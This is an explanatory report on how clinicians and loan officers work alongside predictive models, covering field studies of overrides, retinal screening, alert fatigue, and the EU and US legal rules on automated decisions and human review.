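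Developers usually leave unreadable images out of the test, so the AUC reflects none of this. The system did grade images accurately. *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it.

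### Retinal screening without a reader

An autonomous system gives a result without a specialist looking at the retinal image. In the trial that led to the first US authorisation of such a system in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people in primary care clinics. It detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others. In a 2025 European expert consensus, *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical decision support systems*, Bajramagic, Battelino and colleagues listed retinal screening among the AI tools already available for clinical use.

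These accuracy figures are no better than those for an ophthalmologist assisted by a model. The argument for automation is that many patients never see an ophthalmologist. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. Of the patients in whom the system found a problem, 64% went on to see a specialist.

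A rough calculation shows how much access matters. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy. If 22 see a specialist who makes no mistakes, 22 get a correct diagnosis. If all 100 take an autonomous test that catches 87% of cases, and 64% of the patients it catches then see that specialist, about 56 get a correct diagnosis. The figures come from different groups of patients, so the exact numbers mean little, but no plausible difference in accuracy would reverse the result.

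A clinic could also reach nearly everyone by taking the photograph during the same visit and sending it to a person for grading, so the advantage doesn't come from removing the human reader as such. However, the patient might wait weeks for the result, and some patients would be hard to contact by then. The trial measured completed examinations, so it hasn't shown that automation saves sight. The claim that automation saves money is weaker still. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* describes an economic model in which autonomous screening of children is cost-effective if at least 23% of patients adhere to it, but the model relied on estimates from earlier literature.

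### Alerts that nobody answers

A screening result arrives once a year, whereas glucose alerts may arrive every night. Yang and colleagues' pooled estimates imply that a typical model catches 77% of events such as low blood sugar and gives a false alarm in 20% of the cases where nothing happens. For 1,000 predictions, that works out as follows:

| Risk of the event | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Events missed |
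|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 190 | 17% | 11 |
| 15% | 116 | 170 | 41% | 34 |
| 30% | 231 | 140 | 62% | 69 |

The same model can be useful on one ward and a nuisance on another. On a ward where the risk is 5%, five in six alerts are false. Checking them can still be worthwhile by the threshold rule, but a nurse who has just answered ten false alarms may disagree. If nurses ignore half of the alerts at random, the system catches about 38% of events instead of 77%.

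Alert fatigue on that scale is realistic. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were probably right. A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by limiting alerts to patients already at high risk, but it will then miss more events among everyone else.

### Missing data and different patients

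*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Chronic Disease Care* presents a University of Utah dashboard that estimates how likely each drug option is to bring a patient's HbA1c under control. When a laboratory result is absent, the model treats "missing" as a category alongside low, normal and high, so it can learn whether patients without a certain test tend to do better or worse. But the result is missing because a doctor decided not to order the test. If the clinic starts testing everyone, "missing" disappears from new records and the model loses information it relied on.

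The Utah software sensibly gives no prediction for a treatment change if the records contain too few similar patients who made it. Its published evaluation covers only the accuracy of predictions on held-back records, so it is not known whether patients reach their targets more often when their doctors use the software.

Accuracy also changes when a finished product is used on new patients. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) tested seven retinal systems on images from 23,724 US veterans. Depending on the system, they caught 51% to 86% of patients with retinal disease. Some of these systems were already in clinical use, so a hospital can't assume that a product on the market will work with its own patients and cameras.

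Performance can also differ between groups in the same hospital, but Wang and colleagues found that studies of prediabetes models rarely reported accuracy by demographic or social group. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 128 studies covered only type 1 diabetes and 26 only type 2, although the great majority of people with diabetes have type 2. Bajramagic and colleagues warn that people from ethnic minorities and poorer people have less access to diabetes technology. A model that needs sensor readings will therefore be trained on less data from these groups, and can't be used for patients without a sensor.

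Trials are too small to show whether these tools work equally well for different groups of patients. The trial by Kobayati and colleagues had seven Black participants, three of whom received the algorithm's advice. Large sets of past records are better for finding a gap in accuracy between groups, if they include the relevant outcomes. A hospital that finds a gap still needs to follow its patients to learn whether it affects their treatment.

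## Do loan officers decide better with a model?

It is hard to tell whether loan officers decide better with a model because a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, whereas a hospital can follow every patient it discharges, whether or not a model flagged them. Each field study has had to work around the missing repayment data.

### Refused applicants leave no record

Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them default. A model would also have approved 600, including 450 of the people the officers approved, 30 of whom defaulted. The officers rejected the other 150, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% (if all 150 repaid) to 30% (if none did). The officers' rate of 10% is inside that range, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

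A randomised trial avoids much of the problem if it measures the right thing. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 applicants to each of three groups of officers. As in the earlier example, the bank earns 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 5,000 on each default.

| | Approved | Defaults | Default rate | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 600 | 60 | 10% | 240 |
| Officers with a model | 500 | 40 | 8% | 260 |
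| Very cautious officers | 200 | 4 | 2% | 176 |

The bank earns nothing from applicants it refuses, so it can calculate profit per applicant without knowing whether those people would have repaid. Judging officers by default rate would favour the cautious ones, who earn the bank the least. Even this trial can't show how many applicants each group refused who would have repaid.

Defaults can also be too rare to compare. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines how loan officers adjust a bank's scorecard ratings. The bank's very large portfolio contained only 359 defaults, a rate below 1%, so the researchers modelled the adjustments instead of repayment. A trial would need roughly 35,000 loans in each group to detect a fall in defaults from 1% to 0.8%.

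### Officers against models

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that compared loan officers with models directly, and the models did better in both. Liu (2022) found that officers at a small-business lender in China used fewer of the recorded facts than the model did, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to whatever stood out. In Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's (2025) study of car loans, human underwriters were worse at complex cases and also had an incentive to set the price too low to win the customer.

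A model's risk estimate could help with the first of these weaknesses. It would do little about underpricing, because an underwriter who wants to win the deal may already know that the price is too low. Neither study shows what happens when an officer sees the model's recommendation before deciding.

### More data and a reason

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with a large Asian microlender, a company that makes very small loans. They varied how much information the loan evaluators had, whether they worked with a model, and whether the model's recommendations came with explanations. According to *Better together*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, some evaluators saw 12 standard facts, such as income and payment history, and others saw about 70. The extra facts included alcohol purchases, phone use, spending on online games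 and visits to shopping malls.

The article gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| Model alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with about 70 facts, the model and its explanations | 3.1% |

The paper's abstract supports the direction of the last comparison but gives no percentages. According to the abstract, neither the extra information nor the explanations alone enabled people to improve on the model. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider a case, because an explanation drew attention to an unfamiliar fact and the evaluators connected it with others they had overlooked.

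A fall from 5.2% to 3.1% is large, but the article doesn't report how many applicants each group approved. With the gains and losses in the earlier example, the average profit per loan would rise from 688 to 814. But if the evaluators approved about 15% fewer applicants than the model, total profit would be about the same. The article also gives the difference between 10.6% and 3.1% as 7.3%, when it is 7.5 percentage points.

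### When overrides helped

A second experiment tested the same two factors, whether information was limited or rich and whether the model's reasons were shown. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found that evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, by an amount that varied across the four combinations. The effect of disagreement was nonlinear. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a few well-chosen overrides, and too many overrides made decisions worse.

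The most useful finding is that disagreeing with the algorithm improved decisions when its output seemed inconsistent. For example, a model might recommend refusing a loan even though most of the facts it highlights are signs of a reliable borrower. An evaluator can notice this without knowing anything more about the applicant. Evaluators also often disagreed with the algorithm simply because they judged cases differently, and this kind of disagreement didn't improve decisions.

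Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they overrode it, but helped them choose better cases to override. Explanations did better here than in most laboratory experiments, possibly because the evaluators assessed loans for a living and knew which facts usually go together.

Lu also says the overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. To count wrongful refusals, researchers have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid, and Lu doesn't explain in the interview how they knew. Neither the interview nor the abstract gives the size of any effect. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, and the designs are very similar, so the second experiment is weak independent confirmation of the first.

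### A slider for lenders

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) avoided the problem of missing outcomes by randomising the lenders. The lenders were 428 companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. A scoring company, Credit2B, used a neural network to predict late payment and recommend a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, about half of the lenders received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

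Lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, but didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. Fewer of their customers' debts were sent to collection agencies, and the customers' credit scores at another company rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

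The gains came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private firms that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than the control group. The slider probably helped with private firms without accounts because the model had little data on them, while suppliers knew something about them from regular dealings. For example, one lender's file recorded a customer's promise to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

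Where many lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. Their sales orders also rose by 68% more than the control group's, although a slider seems unlikely to have caused such a large effect within months. If they knowingly accepted more risk to win business, judging them only by late payments would treat a sensible decision as a mistake.

This trial has the strongest design of the field studies, but it compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Even those without the slider could depart from the model, so the trial doesn't show how the model would have done alone. Credit2B didn't record how people moved the slider, and two months is too short to observe most serious losses. The researchers hadn't registered in advance which types of customers they would compare, so the finding about social media needs repeating. Costello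 was on Credit2B's advisory board. The result may not apply to consumer lending, because banks usually know consumers much less well than a supplier knows its regular customers.

### A lender that brought its officers back

At the small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied in China, officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and a model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer make up for high risk by charging more, and competition was pushing it towards a wider range of small businesses.

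The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans.

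The officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, 1,044 yuan more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The officers approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average than the model recommended and charged lower interest. Their profit was about 8.1% of the credit they approved, compared with 9.5% for the model. The officers' larger loans are an advantage if the company has more money than it can lend to good borrowers, but the model does better if money is scarce.

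### What the model would have earned

The model's 12,109 yuan is an estimate, because the company didn't lend on the model's terms. Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with one loan. The model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much from the model's credit line, because it was half as large. The company would then have made 3,491 yuan, so the officer appears to have added 2,442.

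But the borrower drew only 100,000 yuan, which the model would also have allowed. Had the borrower drawn that amount on the model's terms, the profit would have been about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have lost the company 1,049 yuan. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that customers with larger limits borrow more. When they tested the alternative, most of their results weakened.

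The assumption about defaults is harder to defend. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, points out that this assumption gives the model the same defaults that occurred under the officers' decisions. Suppose an officer approves someone the model would have refused, and the borrower defaults. The calculation assumes that the model would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but still counts the same default against it. The calculation therefore leaves out the benefit of avoiding bad borrowers, which is the main reason for having a model. This affects three-fifths of the loans.

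In the sample, 16% of loans became more than ten days overdue at some point, and the other 15,513 never did. Still, few borrowers failed to repay the principal, partly because of the company's collection methods, which could include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates.

The company wasn't allowed to keep data on applicants it refused. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refused anyone the model had approved, so the comparison is missing little data. Liu suggests that the company publish how often this happened. A rate below 5% would be a small concern, but at 20% to 30% the results would need much stronger warnings.

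### What made officers better or worse

The average gain is therefore uncertain, but Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in what makes an officer's contribution larger or smaller. They compared loans in different circumstances and used officers' written comments to identify soft information. The table converts their results into yuan for every 100,000 a customer borrowed:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
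|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1,465 |
| Officer requests documents the model has already processed | 17.6% | −481 |
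| Approval during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −233 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5.0% | −385 |

The first three rows support the usual argument for keeping loan officers. One officer wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a rise in debt came from a home renovation that was now finished. A model given only the debt figures could not have accounted for this.

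These gains may be exaggerated because the sample contains only approved loans. Officers have a reason to write down favourable facts about applicants they want to approve. Liu notes that the results may partly reflect which applicants officers choose to approve when they think they know something the model doesn't.

The losses are larger than the gains, and officers' approval targets are an obvious cause of some of them. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and an officer who was behind could catch up by approving doubtful applications. A model that recommends refusal does little to prevent this, because the officer can override it.

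Chen and colleagues treat loans from other lenders and repeated requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion, but this evidence is indirect. An officer who asks for another bank statement may distrust the model, but may also suspect that the applicant forged the first one. Some aversion clearly existed, since one officer told the researchers that people with more than ten years of experience had better judgment than the model. The researchers also use busy hours and holidays as signs of fatigue, but these are only rough measures.

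### Changing what officers are paid for

In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers equally on the default rate of their loans and the number they approved. The loss associated with a shared home province then shrank from 1,569 to 306 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. The gain associated with family support rose from 204 to 787. Officers apparently became less lenient towards borrowers from their own province and more careful about which promises of family support to believe.

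Other problems got worse. The loss on borrowers with loans elsewhere grew from 1,324 to 1,718 yuan, and the loss during busy hours rose from almost nothing to 603 yuan. Officers who feared being blamed for defaults may have trusted their own checks more and the model less. The loss when officers were behind their colleagues also grew, understandably, since the number of approvals still counted for half of their evaluation.

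The study compared two periods, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time. The sample also excludes loans that customers were still repaying when the researchers collected the data, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The changes in the officers' results may therefore have other causes. Still, a bank that evaluates officers mainly by volume shouldn't expect a better dashboard to make them cautious.

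### A second look at LendingClub

LendingClub, a US online lending platform, set interest rates with an algorithm and selected some borrowers at random for verification by staff. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) matched borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles between 2007 and 2020 and compared those who were verified with those who weren't.

Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who would default even after the researchers accounted for the algorithm's rate. A higher rate can cause default by making a loan harder to repay, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether this explained the link. They concluded that staff had mainly identified riskier borrowers.

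Woo and colleagues think that staff had the same information as the algorithm but interpreted it differently. Verification may instead have produced new information, such as that someone had overstated their income. The distinction matters to a bank because it could feed verified income into a model but couldn't so easily copy a person's judgment. The comparison also depends on how randomly borrowers were selected for verification. LendingClub verified some because it had to, and if the data don't separate them from those it picked at random, verified borrowers may have been riskier from the start.

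A reviewer who only raises rates can help the lender without being fair to borrowers. Woo and colleagues suggest that staff raised some rates simply out of caution, perhaps because they worried about being blamed for a default. If so, two equally reliable borrowers could pay different rates because one happened to be selected for verification.

### When the officer knows nothing extra

Experiments with past loans avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using only cases where it is known whether the borrower repaid. In 2019, Green and Chen asked online workers to predict loan repayment with a model's help. The participants couldn't judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. They weren't lending professionals, so the study is weak evidence about experienced loan officers.

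Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to assess simplified versions of real applications. Some had no AI, some saw the model's exact estimate, and others saw only whether the estimate was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

The 50% cutoff worked best. Participants who saw only whether the estimate was above or below it were four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact figure. They were also six points more accurate than those without AI.

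People can decide better with less information. Suppose an officer distrusts the model and approves applicants only if it gives them at least a 60% chance of repaying. The officer refuses an applicant at 55%, even though approval is more likely to be right. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90%. Applicants in that group may repay 75% of the time on average, so the officer approves them all, including the one at 55%.

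This works because the participants had no useful information that the model lacked. An officer who learns new facts in an interview may still need the exact estimate. The 50% cutoff was also right only because the experiment weighted both errors equally. The bank in the earlier example would need a cutoff of 83.3%.

Even with the best display, participants remained about six points below what they could have achieved by combining the evidence correctly. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI as women, although both were about equally accurate without it. Less experienced staff also gained more, so a bank that tests a display only on its newest employees may overestimate the benefit.

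### Who gains from an override

Overriding a model can reduce one disparity and create another. In the microlender's data, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business, the model treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness. Men were more likely to play, so the model favoured them. The gender gap narrowed when evaluators saw both explanations and the larger set of facts.

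Lu and Zhang attribute this to more careful thinking, and the lower default rate supports their explanation. But people can also narrow a gap by having a bias in the opposite direction. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) analysed decisions by human evaluators on an online microlending platform and found two biases in favour of women, a preference for lending to them and a belief about how they would repay. Evaluators like these could make approval rates more equal by overriding a model that favoured men, even if their overrides were no better than chance at identifying good borrowers.

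Even when soft information is accurate and helps the lender, using it may favour people with connections. At the Chinese lender, family support and referrals were associated with larger contributions from officers. An equally reliable applicant who has no grown children and knows none of the company's clients can't offer either. Favouritism towards people from the officer's home province is easier to judge, because it seems to have cost the lender money as well.

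### What reviewers do in German banks

In the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, staff make much of their contribution before the system gives its recommendation. Front-desk advisers help applicants enter their finances correctly, and experts in the study often named input errors as an obstacle to getting a loan. A study that counts only overrides of the model would miss this work. If a bank moves all applications online, customers have to enter their finances themselves, often without knowing which details matter.

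Risk analysts have more freedom. A credit-risk expert said they sometimes approve a loan despite a poor rating, or refuse one despite a good rating, for other reasons. Some institutions let an employee's bad feeling stop a loan even when the file looks fine, although this is more common for property loans. Colleagues value experience, and experienced analysts quickly decide where to look, but their speed doesn't show that they are looking in the right place.

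The interviews also suggest why two employees looking at the same screen might act differently. A bonus for accurate forecasts encourages caution, while one for lending volume encourages approvals. Someone who expects serious consequences for a mistake may study a case longer but hesitate to depart from the recommendation. Some employees consider human expertise superior, while others think the system is more objective. Several overestimated what the system could do.

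Züger and colleagues didn't measure repayment, so their study can't show which of these employees made better decisions. They recommend that banks document and analyse the system's errors, and put someone in charge of explaining the whole decision process to staff. A bank could also analyse its employees' errors, but only on the loans they approved, because it can't see whether a stopped loan would have been repaid. An employee who stops a loan because of a bad feeling can therefore go on believing it was right.

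## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really decides, as when an employee of a German bank stops a loan because of a bad feeling.

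A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data, which would matter to a hospital that let a readmission model choose patients on its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so applicants don't have to invoke it.

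### When a score counts as the decision

In the leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender would owe her one without having the information to give it.

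The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A credit agency can therefore be making the decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

The court set no percentage, so it is unclear how it would judge the German traffic lights. A yellow light is the easy case, because an analyst decides. With a red light, the officer may override the system, but guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The bank also combines the credit agency's score with its own data, so the agency could argue that the bank does not draw strongly on the score alone.

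A low override rate doesn't prove that officers are failing to use their own judgment, since the system may be very good. A bank that told its officers to override more often might make worse lending decisions, even if it looked better in court. Better evidence of independent judgment would be that officers have time to read the file, can see facts the system lacks, and write down why they agreed or disagreed.

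### What the applicant can find out

A second case concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the operator refused a customer after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

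According to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied. The CJEU did not mean that the company must hand over the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests in private. In the judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU also suggests that a counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough.

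Regulators have begun to apply both rulings. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes an Austrian authority's decision of September 2025 about an energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority found no human involvement and banned the credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. It let the supplier keep its automated check, which it accepted was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for poor transparency. KSV1870 couldn't use the contract exception because it had no contract with the customer.

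That month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate explanations to people whose credit card applications it had refused automatically.

These rights to an explanation depend mainly on whether the decision was automated. If a loan officer refuses an application after reviewing the file carefully, the applicant may be entitled to less information than if a computer had refused it. The EU's AI Act narrows this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, even if a person made it.

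### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, even when a loan officer makes the final decision. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

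Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given flawed advice, so requiring people to remain aware of a bias is a weak safeguard. A developer could meet the requirement with a warning in the manual, but testing whether loan officers catch planted errors would show more about whether they resist the bias.

None of this binds banks or hospitals yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027 and to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028. The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people, so some of the German traffic lights may never come under it, though Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion.

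### Software that a clinician can check

US medical device law also depends on what a person can do with the output. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a sensor.
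2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on January 29 it reissued the new version with a small correction. Its guidance isn't binding, but developers use it to judge whether the agency will expect them to seek authorisation.

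The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, since in 2022 the FDA expected at least two options. Under the new guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer who relies on this enforcement policy takes the risk that the FDA will withdraw it, which it can do without a new law. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, reads the guidance more broadly, as allowing software with a single recommendation to count as "non-device".

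The FDA extends the same restraint to some risk estimates, such as software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device.

The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, because a professional with no time can't review the basis for a recommendation. The January 29 correction removed leftover wording about time-critical decisions, although the FDA still cites both the third and fourth criteria for such decisions in several examples. The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion and says the bias increases when people must act urgently.

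Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only source on automation bias is an aeronautics paper from 2004. The complaint about the source is fair, especially as experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. But the case for the FDA's rule doesn't depend on the bias growing with urgency, because even a sceptical doctor can't check in 30 seconds how researchers validated a model.

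### The same diabetes estimate on two screens

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their dashboard for the risk of type 2 diabetes on both professionals and patients. In the US, the two audiences would put it in different legal positions. The table applies the FDA's guidance to this kind of display and to some others. Where the FDA gives no matching example, the result is a judgment:

| Display | Seen by | Likely status | Main reason |
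|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that an HbA1c test is due | Clinician | Not a device | The FDA lists it as an example |
| Next steps for a patient with prediabetes, based on laboratory glucose | Clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | Separate test results are medical information |
| Long-term risk of diabetes, as one figure | Clinician | Probably no enforcement | Similar to the cardiovascular example |
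| The same figure | Patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |
| Warning of low blood sugar from a continuous sensor | Clinician | Device | It analyses a pattern and is urgent |
| Calculated mealtime insulin dose | Patient | Device | The user is a patient and the decision is urgent |

For the clinician's version, meeting the fourth criterion takes the most work. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. The display should also show when inputs are missing. For Microsoft's readmission model, this would mean telling clinicians that it missed 159 of the 183 patients who returned. A model barely better than chance could still meet the criterion if its developer described its weakness honestly.

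Readmission estimates are harder to classify. The FDA considers software a device if it uses daily readings to predict hospital stays for heart failure. It does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A 30-day readmission estimate calculated once, at discharge, from diagnoses and laboratory tests looks more like the transplant software. If the hospital recalculated the estimate every morning from home sensor readings, it would look more like the heart failure software.

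The patient's version is a device even if its model, inputs and figure are identical to the clinician's. Its developer may not need authorisation, because under other policies the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software. The dashboard's own test gives some support for treating patients differently, since they understood it less well than professionals did. But a patient at home may have time to read an explanation that a clinician has to skip.

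### Reasons for refusing a loan

A US lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, also require lenders to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that failing to reach the required score isn't a sufficient reason.

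The source of the reasons depends on who made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets this out in the official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under a US version of the traffic light:

- After a red light, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.
- If the system passes an applicant and an officer then refuses, the reasons must be ones the officer reviewed, even if the system had scored the same factors.
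- After a yellow light and a refusal by an analyst, the reasons must come from both.

An analyst's bad feeling would not be a lawful reason for refusing a loan, because the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record. An officer who refuses a loan after reading a risk estimate on a dashboard has used both the model and their own judgment, so a careful lender would probably treat the refusal like the yellow light.

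The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These can disagree. The earlier applicant, who earned $40,000 and used 60% of their credit, had a score one point too low. With invented averages, the comparison looks like this:

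| | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for income | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Points for credit use | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 |

The applicant loses the most points on credit use when compared with people who just passed (0.8, against 0.2 on income), but on income when compared with all applicants (2.0, against 0.5 on credit use). This model has only two inputs, so the notice could give both as reasons. With 13 inputs and the recommended maximum of four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

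The lender also doesn't have to explain in the notice how the applicant could do better next time. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how many years would have been enough.

The CFPB once gave more specific guidance on AI in two circulars, 2022-03 and 2023-03. According to an archived press release from the CFPB (2025), lenders had to give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm made them hard to identify, and couldn't just tick a box on a sample form. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

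Under the commentary, a lender must still disclose the factors it actually scored and may not leave out a main one, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. A lender that can't identify the main reasons for its model's decisions therefore can't write a lawful notice. Applicants can no longer cite a current federal document that explicitly applies this rule to AI, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains how lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court.

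### Sex, age and unequal results

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The loan model in Microsoft's demonstration uses gender as an input, so a US lender couldn't use it, even with an officer's review. The lender also couldn't fix the unequal error rates by setting separate thresholds for men and women, because those thresholds would depend on sex.

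The law treats age differently, allowing freer use of it in a model than in a person's judgment. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if an age of 62 or over doesn't count against the applicant. An officer may consider age only to judge something else, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid.

The rules also let applicants present soft information. A lender that considers credit history must, at the applicant's request, consider evidence that the history misrepresents the applicant. A fully automated lender needs a way to do this, and a web form without a free-text field may not be enough.

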